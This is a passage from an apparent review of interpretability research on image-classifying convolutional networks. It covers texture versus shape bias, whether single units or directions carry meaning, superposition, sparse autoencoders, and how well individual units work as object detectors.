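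The measurement may be somewhat too low, because a unit that responds only when most of an outline is present, even with gaps, would barely react to any single 11-pixel square. The measurement also varies around its average, which is 72 ± 20 pixels for the scene network.

### Classifying from small patches

ImageNet classification requires little information about whole objects. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks called BagNets by altering ResNet-50 so that each output of its last convolutional layer depended on only a small patch of the image. A BagNet computes the evidence for every class from each patch separately and averages it over the image, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result. The correct label was among the top five predictions for 80.5% of images with patches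 17 pixels wide, about the same as AlexNet, and for 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide.

The most informative patches often showed small, recognisable details. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A unit that responds to those fingers would help predict the label "tench" even if it didn't respond to any part of a fish.

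BagNets show what is sufficient for the task, but ordinary networks may use more. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16 on images scrambled by an algorithm that preserves local texture but destroys overall shape. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder. The algorithm preserves statistics of hidden-layer activations, so this was probably an easy test for a network like VGG-16.

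In their other test, they masked squares of an unscrambled image one at a time, added up the drops in evidence for the class, and compared the sum with the drop from masking all the squares together. If the network only adds up local evidence, these two values should be equal. For VGG-16, they were nearly equal when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so they used larger spatial relationships.

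### A cat with elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur. To separate the two, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 object photographs with 48 textures from the same 16 categories and produced 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Four ImageNet classifiers and human participants then assigned each image to a category. The score counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

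shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. The networks chose it much less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet is the shallowest of the four and chose the shape most often, so using a deeper network did not bring the results closer to people's choices here.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images with the same labels had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the originals. A network of this depth can therefore learn to classify by shape, but training on ordinary photographs with class labels doesn't require it to. Small patches were no longer enough to classify the repainted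 images, and a 9-pixel BagNet's accuracy was 10.0% on them, compared with 70.0% on the originals.

This is a serious problem for the names given to late units. Dogs nearly always have fur, so a unit that responds to fur will have dogs among its strongest images, and its activation will overlap well with outlined dogs. The cue-conflict test measures only the network's final answer. To test whether a particular unit responds to shape or texture, one would have to record its activation for a dog shape with another texture and for dog fur on another shape. Bau and colleagues used stylised images in a supplementary analysis of how sensitive individual units are to texture and shape, but in their main article they draw no conclusion from it about the object units.

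The evidence a network uses to recognise a class can be mixed. Alsallakh and colleagues examined the strawberry class unit by unit and found that the four most relevant units in a middle layer of GoogLeNet responded to red things, dotted things, things with bumps and roughly triangular natural objects, but none was a strawberry detector. Pictures of unripe strawberries didn't activate the unit for red, and the network often misclassified them.

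### Was it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise strong objections to the cue-conflict result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed "texture" also carried colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in a network that adds up local evidence. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

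Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 20 human participants and 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, and a smoothing filter that mostly spares edges reduced the texture.

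| Share of original accuracy kept | ResNet-50, basic training |
|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 80% |
| Large tiles shuffled | 83% |
| Small tiles shuffled | 28% |

People kept 76% of their accuracy with the small tiles. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended strongly on local shape. The networks trained on images and text came closest to people.

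These figures suggest that "texture" is the wrong word for what the older networks used, but the comparison is uneven. By the study's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 20%. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet.

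The tile sizes are still informative. In an image 224 pixels wide, the large tiles are about 75 pixels across and the small ones about 37. ResNet-50 classified images well when the large tiles were shuffled, but not when the small ones were. This suggests that it relies on patterns bigger than a patch of fur and smaller than a whole animal, such as a face or a wheel. That fits the field of about 70 pixels that Zhou and colleagues measured, although they studied a different network.

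The dispute was still open in 2026. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of conflict images in which the shape or the texture is ambiguous. The shape share also does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network with 100 shape answers and 300 texture answers gets 25%, and so does one with 300 and 900, although the first matched neither cue in 880 of the 1,280 images and the second in only 80.

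*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a new conflict test on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Standard image networks still classified mostly by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues about the benefit of language. But the test again forces a choice between two cues, so it doesn't answer their objection to the older result. For the networks of 2012 to 2015, it is safest to say that a late "dog" unit probably responds to local patterns typical of dogs, which may be fur, a snout or both.

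### Broad groups come first

Related categories form groups inside these networks. Alsallakh and colleagues tabulated which ImageNet classes a network mistook for which others. When they sorted the table by similarity, more than 98% of the mistakes fell within two large blocks, one for natural things and one for artefacts. If the mistakes were random, only about half would fall within two blocks of similar size. Each block also contained smaller blocks, even though the networks had been given 1,000 separate labels with no information about how they were related.

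The two large blocks were already visible after AlexNet's first pass through the training data. When the researchers trained linear classifiers on successive layers, the early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output did. Narrow groups and single classes required later layers. If "abstract" means general, as "animal" is more general than "poodle", the most abstract distinctions are available first and depth adds the specific ones.

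Single units follow a different pattern. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for units whose responses were consistently high for wheeled vehicles and consistently low for everything else. They found none in an early layer of GoogLeNet but several in a later one. Some of the later units that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because vehicles and mammals share a pose. No unit stood out for the group "devices".

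These exceptions suggest that the groups reflect visual similarity more than meaning. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in nested categories, and things that are close in WordNet often look alike. Where meaning and appearance differ, the networks' groups tended to match appearance. For example, the network often confused two groups of fruit that are in distant branches of WordNet. Features shared within a group were often based on shape, pose or background, with background being important for fish.

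The choice of labels also shapes the groups. Yosinski and colleagues counted 118 kinds of dog among the 1,000 classes, so training rewards fine distinctions between dogs, and the network has many chances to confuse them. Some labels overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "missile" and "projectile". Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes. Confusions between these classes come from the label set, so no improvement in the hidden layers could remove them.

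The groups can also help with training. Alsallakh and colleagues added temporary outputs to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained them to predict broad groups, starting with three at the first layer. The share of images whose correct label was missing from the five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. They attribute the whole gain to the class hierarchy, but they report no version in which the extra outputs learned arbitrary groups, so some of the gain could come from giving the early layers their own training signal.

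## Is meaning carried by single units or by the whole layer?

The pictures, names and scores described so far all belong to single units. Researchers study units partly because they are easy to pick out, which doesn't show that they are the right thing to study. At each position in the image, a layer of 256 units outputs 256 numbers, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and the axes together form the natural basis. Researchers can examine any other direction, which is a weighted sum of the units, just as easily by finding the images that give it the largest value.

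### Random directions look meaningful too

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this with random weights. From a set of images that the network had not trained on, they picked those with the largest values of

- ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ for unit i
- ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for a random direction v

Here φ(x) is the list of the layer's values for image x, and e_i is a list with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

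"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first compared single units with random directions in a convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The images that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Some of the descriptions needed an "or", both for units and for random directions. The paper then repeated the test on AlexNet with ImageNet's validation images, and again the top images seemed to belong together in both cases. It concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning probably lies in the space as a whole.

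If a unit's top nine images are all dog faces, but so are the top nine for a random mixture of units, then the dog faces don't make the unit special. They might only show that the layer gives similar values to similar images, so that the top images for almost any mixture of units resemble one another. A unit's top images would then be weak evidence for claims about that unit in particular.

The evidence was thin, however. For the digits, the paper shows four units and four random directions, and the researchers judged by eye whether the images belonged together. They didn't count failures or ask raters who didn't know which rows came from units. With only ten digits, almost any rule for choosing images will often return several of the same digit.

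### Rotating a layer

*Network Dissection* tested two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's activation space match nameable concepts, so a single unit is no more likely to match one than any other direction. The second is that such directions are unusual and training aligns single units with them. Rotating the axes should leave the number of matches about the same under the first hypothesis and reduce it under the second.

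The researchers took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the space without changing any distances, and replaced the layer's values f(x) with Qf(x), so that each new value was a weighted sum of all 256 units. They then scored the new values against the labelled concepts in Broden, as they had scored the units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations, Q^α with α between 0 and 1, reduced the number more as α increased.

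The rotation removes no information. If two units have values a = 3 and b = 1, the rotated values 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b are 2.6 and −1.8. Applying the transposed matrix Qᵀ recovers the original values, since 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3 and 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1. If g is the rest of the network and r = Qf(x) is the vector of rotated values, then g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same predictions as g(f(x)). Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy even if one has far more nameable units than the other.

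Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked that a network can learn to use the rotated values. They froze an AlexNet up to its last pooling step and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the ordinary values and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and on an ImageNet network. The number of unique detectors dropped in both, and dropped more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

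### How both results can hold

One experiment looks only at the images that produce the strongest responses, while Network Dissection also counts weaker responses. Suppose unit A responds only to dogs and unit B only to cars, each with a value of 10. The direction 0.6A + 0.8B gives 6 for dogs and 8 for cars, so its top nine images are all cars and look just as consistent as unit B's. If Network Dissection's threshold includes both dogs and cars, and these cover equal areas, the direction has an IoU of 0.5 with "car", compared with 1 for unit B.

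A real rotation mixes far more than two units. The weights in a random direction through 256 dimensions are typically about 1/16 in size and half are negative, so no single unit dominates. The top images may still come from one small cluster, but the strongest 0.5% of responses will usually include a mixture of things.

In the longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best direction after a random rotation. The unit was usually better in both its top images and its IoU. For "head", the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

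The random-direction test therefore still counts against arguments that rely only on top images. But the rotation test contradicts the broader conclusion drawn from it, at least in AlexNet's conv5, where single units match named concepts much better than random directions do. The rotation test compares the natural basis only with random ones, so it doesn't show that the natural basis is the best available. A well-chosen combination of a few units might match a concept better than any single unit.

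### Why training might favour single units

A network made only of weighted sums would have no reason to prefer its own axes, because the next layer could undo any rotation. Rectification changes this, since it acts on each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes a network can make to the values entering a rectifier and still compensate for afterwards. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B with

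relu(Ax) = B · relu(x) for all x.

A matrix applied before ReLU can be undone by another matrix afterwards only if it just reorders the units and multiplies each one by a positive number. Rotations generally don't meet this condition. For example, ReLU turns the pairs (3, −1) and (1.4, 0.2) into (3, 0) and (1.4, 0.2), which later layers can tell apart. If the pairs are rotated first, with the network's weights unchanged, they become (1, −3) and (1, −1). ReLU then turns both into (1, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference. Network Dissection avoided this problem by rotating the layer's output, which loses no information.

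Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They transformed the values entering one rectified layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reordering and rescaling did.

They then repeated the rotation test on three ImageNet networks. In a ResNet-50, each block of layers adds its result to its own input, and a ReLU normally follows the addition. Rotation reduced the share of nameable units in the ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It did not reduce the share in a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU, and it raised the share in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks a ReLU at that point. This is good evidence that rectification makes single units easier to name than mixtures of units. However, the two networks without the ReLU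 had far fewer nameable units before rotation, so the share had less room to fall.

If single units were the network's natural parts, two networks trained from different random starts should have much the same units in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, allowing the connection only to reorder and rescale the units. At all but one of the layers they tried, accuracy fell by less than about 10 points from 91%. When the connection could form any weighted sums of the units, the combined network lost almost no accuracy. Much of the difference between the networks therefore came from the order and scale of their units, but some units in one network seem to correspond to mixtures of units in the other.

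### The puzzle of batch normalisation

Batch normalisation speeds up training by standardising each unit's values across a batch of images. *Network Dissection* compared the scene-trained AlexNet with a version that used it in every convolutional layer. The normalised version was slightly more accurate (50.5% compared with 50.0%) but had significantly fewer nameable units. Three repeats of the ordinary network from different random starts had similar numbers of detectors, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the drop.

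To explain the drop measured in AlexNet, the researchers conjectured that batch normalisation "whitens" the values and makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training, which would have an effect like that of the random rotations. They didn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Standard batch normalisation rescales units one at a time and doesn't remove the correlations between them, as full whitening would. The network also keeps its rectifiers, which should still favour the natural basis by the argument of Godfrey and colleagues. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation and had more unique detectors than any other architecture in the longer study, although its last layer also has many more units than AlexNet's.

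### Counting the units behind a concept

A network may spread one concept over many units, even if single units match names better than random directions do. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, tested how many of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units a linear classifier needs to recognise each of 20 kinds of object. They trained a classifier on all the units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few.

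For "person", one unit was enough to reach half of the full performance, and 15 units were enough to reach 90%. For "cat" the numbers were 2 and 20, and for "sofa" 25 and 100. The median class needed 10 units for half and 40 for 90%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a few classes, such as bicycles and people, come close to having their own unit, while most of the code is distributed across many units.

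These counts probably conflict less with the idea of nameable units than they seem to. A bus classifier could combine units for wheels, windows and roads, so the code for "bus" would be distributed even though each unit had a clear meaning. Different classes also shared few of their 50 most useful units, although related classes shared more. That pattern fits loose groups of specialised units better than a code in which every unit contributes to every class.

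Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared combinations with single units on Network Dissection's own task. For each of 682 concepts in Broden, they trained a set of weights w_k, one for each unit, to outline the concept in an image:

M(x) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

A_k(x) is the activation map of unit k, T_k is its usual threshold, and the bracketed term is 1 where the unit exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum of these terms to a number between 0 and 1, and the method marks a pixel as part of the concept if that number is above one half. A similar comparison used each unit's average value to detect whether a concept appears anywhere in the image. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit on images left out of training.

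| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations of units did better than single units for most concepts in every layer, and even for some colours they did up to four times as well. This is partly expected, because a single unit is just a combination with one non-zero weight, so with perfect training and enough data a combination should never do worse. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the cases where combinations did worse involved concepts with few example images or very small objects.

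In conv5, performance on the outlining task peaked with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The layer has 256 units, so the numbers for parts and objects are small fractions of it. These concepts are therefore neither confined to one unit nor spread evenly across the layer.

A single unit could also serve several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5 appeared to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped to outline sheep, horses and cows. This is plausibly a single meaning, though broader than any of the three labels. Many other units were never the best match for any concept.

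For a typical concept, the best single unit also missed many images because its activation never exceeded the threshold. Examples drawn from the whole range of scores, not just the top, showed this clearly. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination usually produced a sensible outline even on its weaker examples, while the best single unit did so only on its better ones.

The two views partly agree. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, the units that outlined a concept well on their own also tended to receive large positive weights in the fitted combination. A picture of a unit that outlines dogs well therefore shows part of how the layer represents dogs. On the available evidence, single units match named concepts better than random directions do, and fitted combinations match them better still.

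A fitted combination also has a weakness. Its weights come from labelled examples that the researchers supplied, so it shows what can be read from the layer, but not how the network divides up its information. The learned weights for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to those for "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### More features than units

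Polysemantic units, such as the GoogLeNet unit that responds to both cats and car fronts, are harder to reconcile with the idea that each unit has one meaning. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) describe another unit, in a late layer of the same architecture, that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. They note that the widely used PyTorch version of this network, unlike the original, has batch normalisation, so results from the two versions may not be interchangeable.

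One explanation is superposition. A layer may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units. Black and colleagues, following work by Elhage and others, explain how rectification can keep these patterns apart. In a simplified version of their example, two units represent three features. Unit A is active for cat ears and car wheels, and unit B for dog noses and car wheels. Three units in the next layer can then separate the three features.

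| Present at this position | A | B | Cat ear: relu(A − B) | Dog nose: relu(B − A) | Wheel: relu(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat ear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog nose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat ear and dog nose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows come out correctly, even though A and B each have two unrelated meanings. The last row is wrong because a cat's ear together with a dog's nose looks the same as a wheel. If that combination is rare, the mistake does little harm, and the network can represent an extra feature. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at once.

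If networks work this way, A has no single right name, because its two meanings have nothing in common. Choosing a direction instead of a unit doesn't fully solve the problem. The direction that adds A and B equally responds most to wheels, but it also responds half as strongly to cat ears and to dog noses. Black and colleagues point out another problem with directions. Multiplying all of a layer's values by the same number leaves the direction unchanged but can change which later units exceed their thresholds, and therefore what the network predicts. When they scaled a layer's values for an image of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah.

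A polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that units can acquire several meanings incidentally, and that even units in an untrained network may be polysemantic. Recovering the separate features from the layer would be better evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to do this without labelled concepts. It takes the list h of a layer's values and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out, approximates it as

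h ≈ Dz, with z = σ(W_in · h + b_in)

Each column of D is a direction in the layer's space, the entries of z measure how strongly each direction is present, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Training adjusts D, W_in and b_in so that Dz stays close to h while most entries of z are zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that D needs many more columns than the layer has units because, under superposition, there may be far more features than dimensions.

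In the example above, the columns could be (1, 0) for cat ears, (0, 1) for dog noses and (1, 1) for wheels. The values (1, 1) then have two exact explanations: a wheel, or an ear and a nose together. Sparsity favours the wheel, because it needs only one non-zero entry.

Researchers developed recent versions of this method mainly on language models and then applied them to image networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used an autoencoder on the early layers of GoogLeNet, where Olah and colleagues had found a family of curve units for different orientations, with some gaps. The autoencoder recovered additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, along with other features that were not apparent from single units. This is one of the more persuasive results because the known curve units give a clear idea of what a missing one should look like.

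*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a later study of the same network, reports examples of superposition across layers. If that holds up, even examining a whole layer may not be enough to find some features.

Testing whether the recovered directions are better than units requires a measure that applies to both. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes one that doesn't depend on naming what a direction detects. It averages the similarity between every pair of images in a large, varied set, giving more weight to images that activate the direction strongly. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the images that activate the direction strongly resemble one another. This improves on judging nine photographs by eye because it uses more than the top few images.

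The score is also biased towards narrow directions. A direction that responds only to pugs will probably score higher than one that responds equally well to all dogs, though both have a clear meaning. An autoencoder with many times more directions than the layer has units can divide its subject matter more finely, which could raise its scores without finding the features that the network uses.

Critics also doubt that the directions are a stable property of the network. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue from theory that different training runs of a sparse autoencoder are likely to produce different sets of directions from the same layer, which matches common experience. A unit, by contrast, stays the same each time it is examined. The paper proposes changes to the autoencoder's design and training that make the results more stable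 and also reduce the reconstruction error.

Researchers can study part of the problem with synthetic data, where they know the true directions. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixed 1,024 directions in a space of 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When the directions were independent, all the autoencoders did well. When the directions shared a large common component, the standard designs became severely unstable. Related visual concepts may well overlap in this way. ImageNet's 118 kinds of dog presumably share a lot inside the network, so the dog features that people most want to separate could be among the hardest to recover reliably.

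## How good are the units as detectors?

A detector in the strong sense misses few instances of its object and rarely responds to anything else. Gale and colleagues tested whether any units in AlexNet come close to this standard by applying several measures to the same units, including some that other groups had used when they reported object detectors. The measures often gave conflicting results.

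### One unit, several grades

The researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the responses of 233 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and of 2,738 and 2,239 units in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Their main measures were:

- Precision: the share of a unit's 60 strongest images that belong to a single ImageNet class.
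- Class selectivity: (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest), where μ_A is the unit's mean response to the class with the highest mean, and μ_rest is its mean response to all other images.
- Recall at perfect precision: the share of a class that excites the unit more than any image from any other class does.
- Maximum informedness: the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, for the class and threshold that make this difference largest.

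A "grandmother cell" would score 1 for recall at perfect precision. The highest-scoring unit, unit 255 in fc7, responds to monarch butterflies and scored 0.08. At least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did. The same unit had a precision of 0.97 and a class selectivity of 0.90.

Class selectivity gave the highest scores of any measure. In fc7, 1,487 units scored above 0.9 for selectivity, but only 14 did so for precision. The selectivity formula compares average responses, and many units don't respond to most images. If a unit responds to only one photograph, that photograph's class gets a perfect score of 1, even though the unit misses every other member of the class. One fc7 unit had selectivity scores of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images it responded to most strongly was the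 orangutan.

Precision is stricter here than in the 2014 naming task, where workers could choose any theme. A perfect wheel unit would have cars, bicycles and tractors among its strongest images, so no single class would dominate. Gale and colleagues mainly tested whether units detect ImageNet's classes, and their results are weaker evidence about detectors for parts or broader groups.

### The monarch butterfly unit

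Unit 1199 in fc6 has a precision of 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show monarch butterflies. By the 75% standard of 2014, it is a monarch detector. But the test images include 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 are less than 5% of the total. The other monarchs produce responses across the unit's whole range, and 72 produce none.

With a lower threshold, the unit detects more monarchs but also more images of other things. Its maximum informedness is 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the corresponding threshold are false alarms. They report the same for the unit with the highest informedness in the network, 0.91, which also responds to monarchs.

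The 99% is the share of images above the threshold that don't show monarchs. It can't be the false-alarm rate as the paper's methods section defines it, which is the share of all non-monarch images that exceed the threshold, because the informedness would then be close to zero. The 99% depends heavily on how rare monarchs are, and they make up only 0.17% of the images.

Suppose the unit has a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, which would give an informedness of 0.82.

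| | Monarchs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,142 | 72,030 |
| Below the threshold | 99 | 648,265 |
| Total | 1,241 | 720,295 |

The unit's activation is above the threshold for 92% of monarch images and below it for 90% of other images, yet about 98% of the images above the threshold are not monarchs. For monarchs to make up half of the images above the threshold, the unit would have to keep detecting 92% of them while exceeding the threshold on only about one in 630 of the other images.

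The reported "more than 99%" is also slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means the false-alarm rate is at most 0.09, so with these numbers of images, false alarms can make up at most about 98% of detections. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

The rarity of monarchs therefore explains most of the alarming percentage, but it doesn't make the unit a good monarch detector. In this example, the unit is active on 72,000 other images, as many as 100 average classes contain. It also doesn't respond at all to 72 monarchs, so it misses them at any threshold, and that failure doesn't depend on how rare monarchs are. Recall at perfect precision is a harsher test, because one odd or mislabelled photograph among 720,000 can ruin a unit's score. But the pattern was similar when the researchers allowed 5% of the images to be false alarms.

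The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues presented as a success had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. That gives an informedness (twice the balanced accuracy minus 1) of about 0.71, somewhat lower than the butterfly unit's. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ. Still, the dispute seems to be more about what to call a unit of this quality than about how well such units perform.

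### Synthetic pictures that people couldn't name

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people see objects in synthetic pictures of AlexNet's units. They generated 100 pictures for each of 3,299 units, using a separate image generator to make them look natural. For each unit, five or six people judged whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common.

| Layer | Units tested | Average share of "yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" |
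|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% |

Only 11 of the 256 conv5 units (4.3%) had pictures that people consistently saw as an object. But the test misses many units whose meaning is not in doubt. About 40% of the output units also fell short of the 80% mark, even though each is trained to respond to a known class. The test also left out nameable patterns that aren't objects, because participants had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture.

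When people described the photographs that conv5 units in a scene-trained AlexNet responded to, they named almost half of the units after objects. That share may be too high, since photographs show whole objects even when a unit responds to only a part, though synthetic pictures may lead people to name too few units after objects.

A recognisable picture was also a poor guide to the unit's other responses. For conv5 units with a consistent name, the name matched the class of the photograph that produced the strongest response only about a third of the time. People saw dogs in the pictures for one unit, and the photograph it responded to most strongly showed a retriever, but on average the unit responded most strongly to the class "monitor".

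### Is an IoU of 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that it isn't explained further. He adds that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.30, which he reads as only a 30% match between unit and concept.

The argument from the best examples is weaker than the objection to the cut-off, because a score of 0.30 can be close to the maximum when a concept covers more pixels than the unit can mark at its threshold. The objection to the cut-off is that a unit can pass even when most of its active area lies outside the concept.

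Raising the cut-off would help only if a higher IoU meant better performance on new images. An appendix by Gale and colleagues has the data to check this for one concept, buses. They tested every unit that Network Dissection had labelled a bus detector in certain layers of three networks. The test set was 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes.

| Network | "Bus" units | IoU | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
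|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 8–53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0–41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0–58 |

A random set of 100 images would usually contain no buses, so 58 is far above chance. But none of the 49 units reaches the 75% standard, mostly because of false alarms. Every unit gave some response to at least 93% of buses, but also to between 22% and 97% of the other images.

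IoU was a useful guide in VGG-16 but not in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. In VGG-16, the two units with an IoU of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses among their strongest images, while the two with the lowest IoU had 8 and 12. In the GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest IoU had no buses among its 100 strongest images. An IoU cut-off of 0.10 would have kept that unit and another without any buses, and rejected the two units with the most buses, 58 and 52.

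A stricter cut-off would leave fewer detectors but would not reliably remove the wrong names. The names came from Broden's images, and a unit may respond to a feature that appears on buses there but on other objects in ImageNet.

### Which parts of objects have a detector?

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) started with 105 labelled parts, such as wheels, heads and tails, and looked for units that detect them. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to detect objects.

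They treated each peak in a unit's activation map as a guess at the location of a part. A peak doesn't show how large the part is, so they trained a regressor, a simple predictive model, to turn each guess into a box of suitable size and position. A guess counted as correct if its box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4 with the true box. They scored the guesses by average precision (AP), which is high only if a unit detects most instances of the part with few false alarms. Because one unit may not cover all the appearances of a part, they also searched for the best combination of units.

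By this measure, 34 of the 105 parts had a detector, meaning the best combination in layer 5 reached an AP above 30%. When false alarms were ignored, combinations covered more than half of the instances for 71 parts. So for many parts, some set of units responds to most examples but also to a lot of other things.

The researchers deliberately made the test easy by showing the network only the area around each object, using images from its training set, and giving every unit its own regressor for each part. Without the regressors, the average AP of the best single units in layer 5 fell from 19.0% to 6.1%. Results for the best single unit in the first and last convolutional layers suggest where this help mattered most.

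| Part | AP, layer 1 | AP, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Horse torso | 48.7% | 65.2% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2% | 57.1% |
| Cat head | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Person's head | 6.6% | 58.2% |
| Cat eye | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Person's foot | 0.4% | 1.6% |

A first-layer unit responds to a patch 11 pixels wide, so it can't recognise the body of a bottle. Its score of 73% for that part must come largely from the cropping and the regressor, since a bottle's body fills much the same area in every crop. High layer 5 scores for large parts are therefore weak evidence that the units detect them, and the count of 34 may be too high. The results for heads and wheels are more convincing because the scores rise steeply from layer 1 to layer 5.

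Larger parts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and AP. Wheels and heads scored well for their size, apparently because they are useful for recognising the object. Fine-tuning made little difference overall. A version trained only on ImageNet's class labels reached an average AP of 23.2% for combinations of units, compared with 24.2% for the fine-tuned network.

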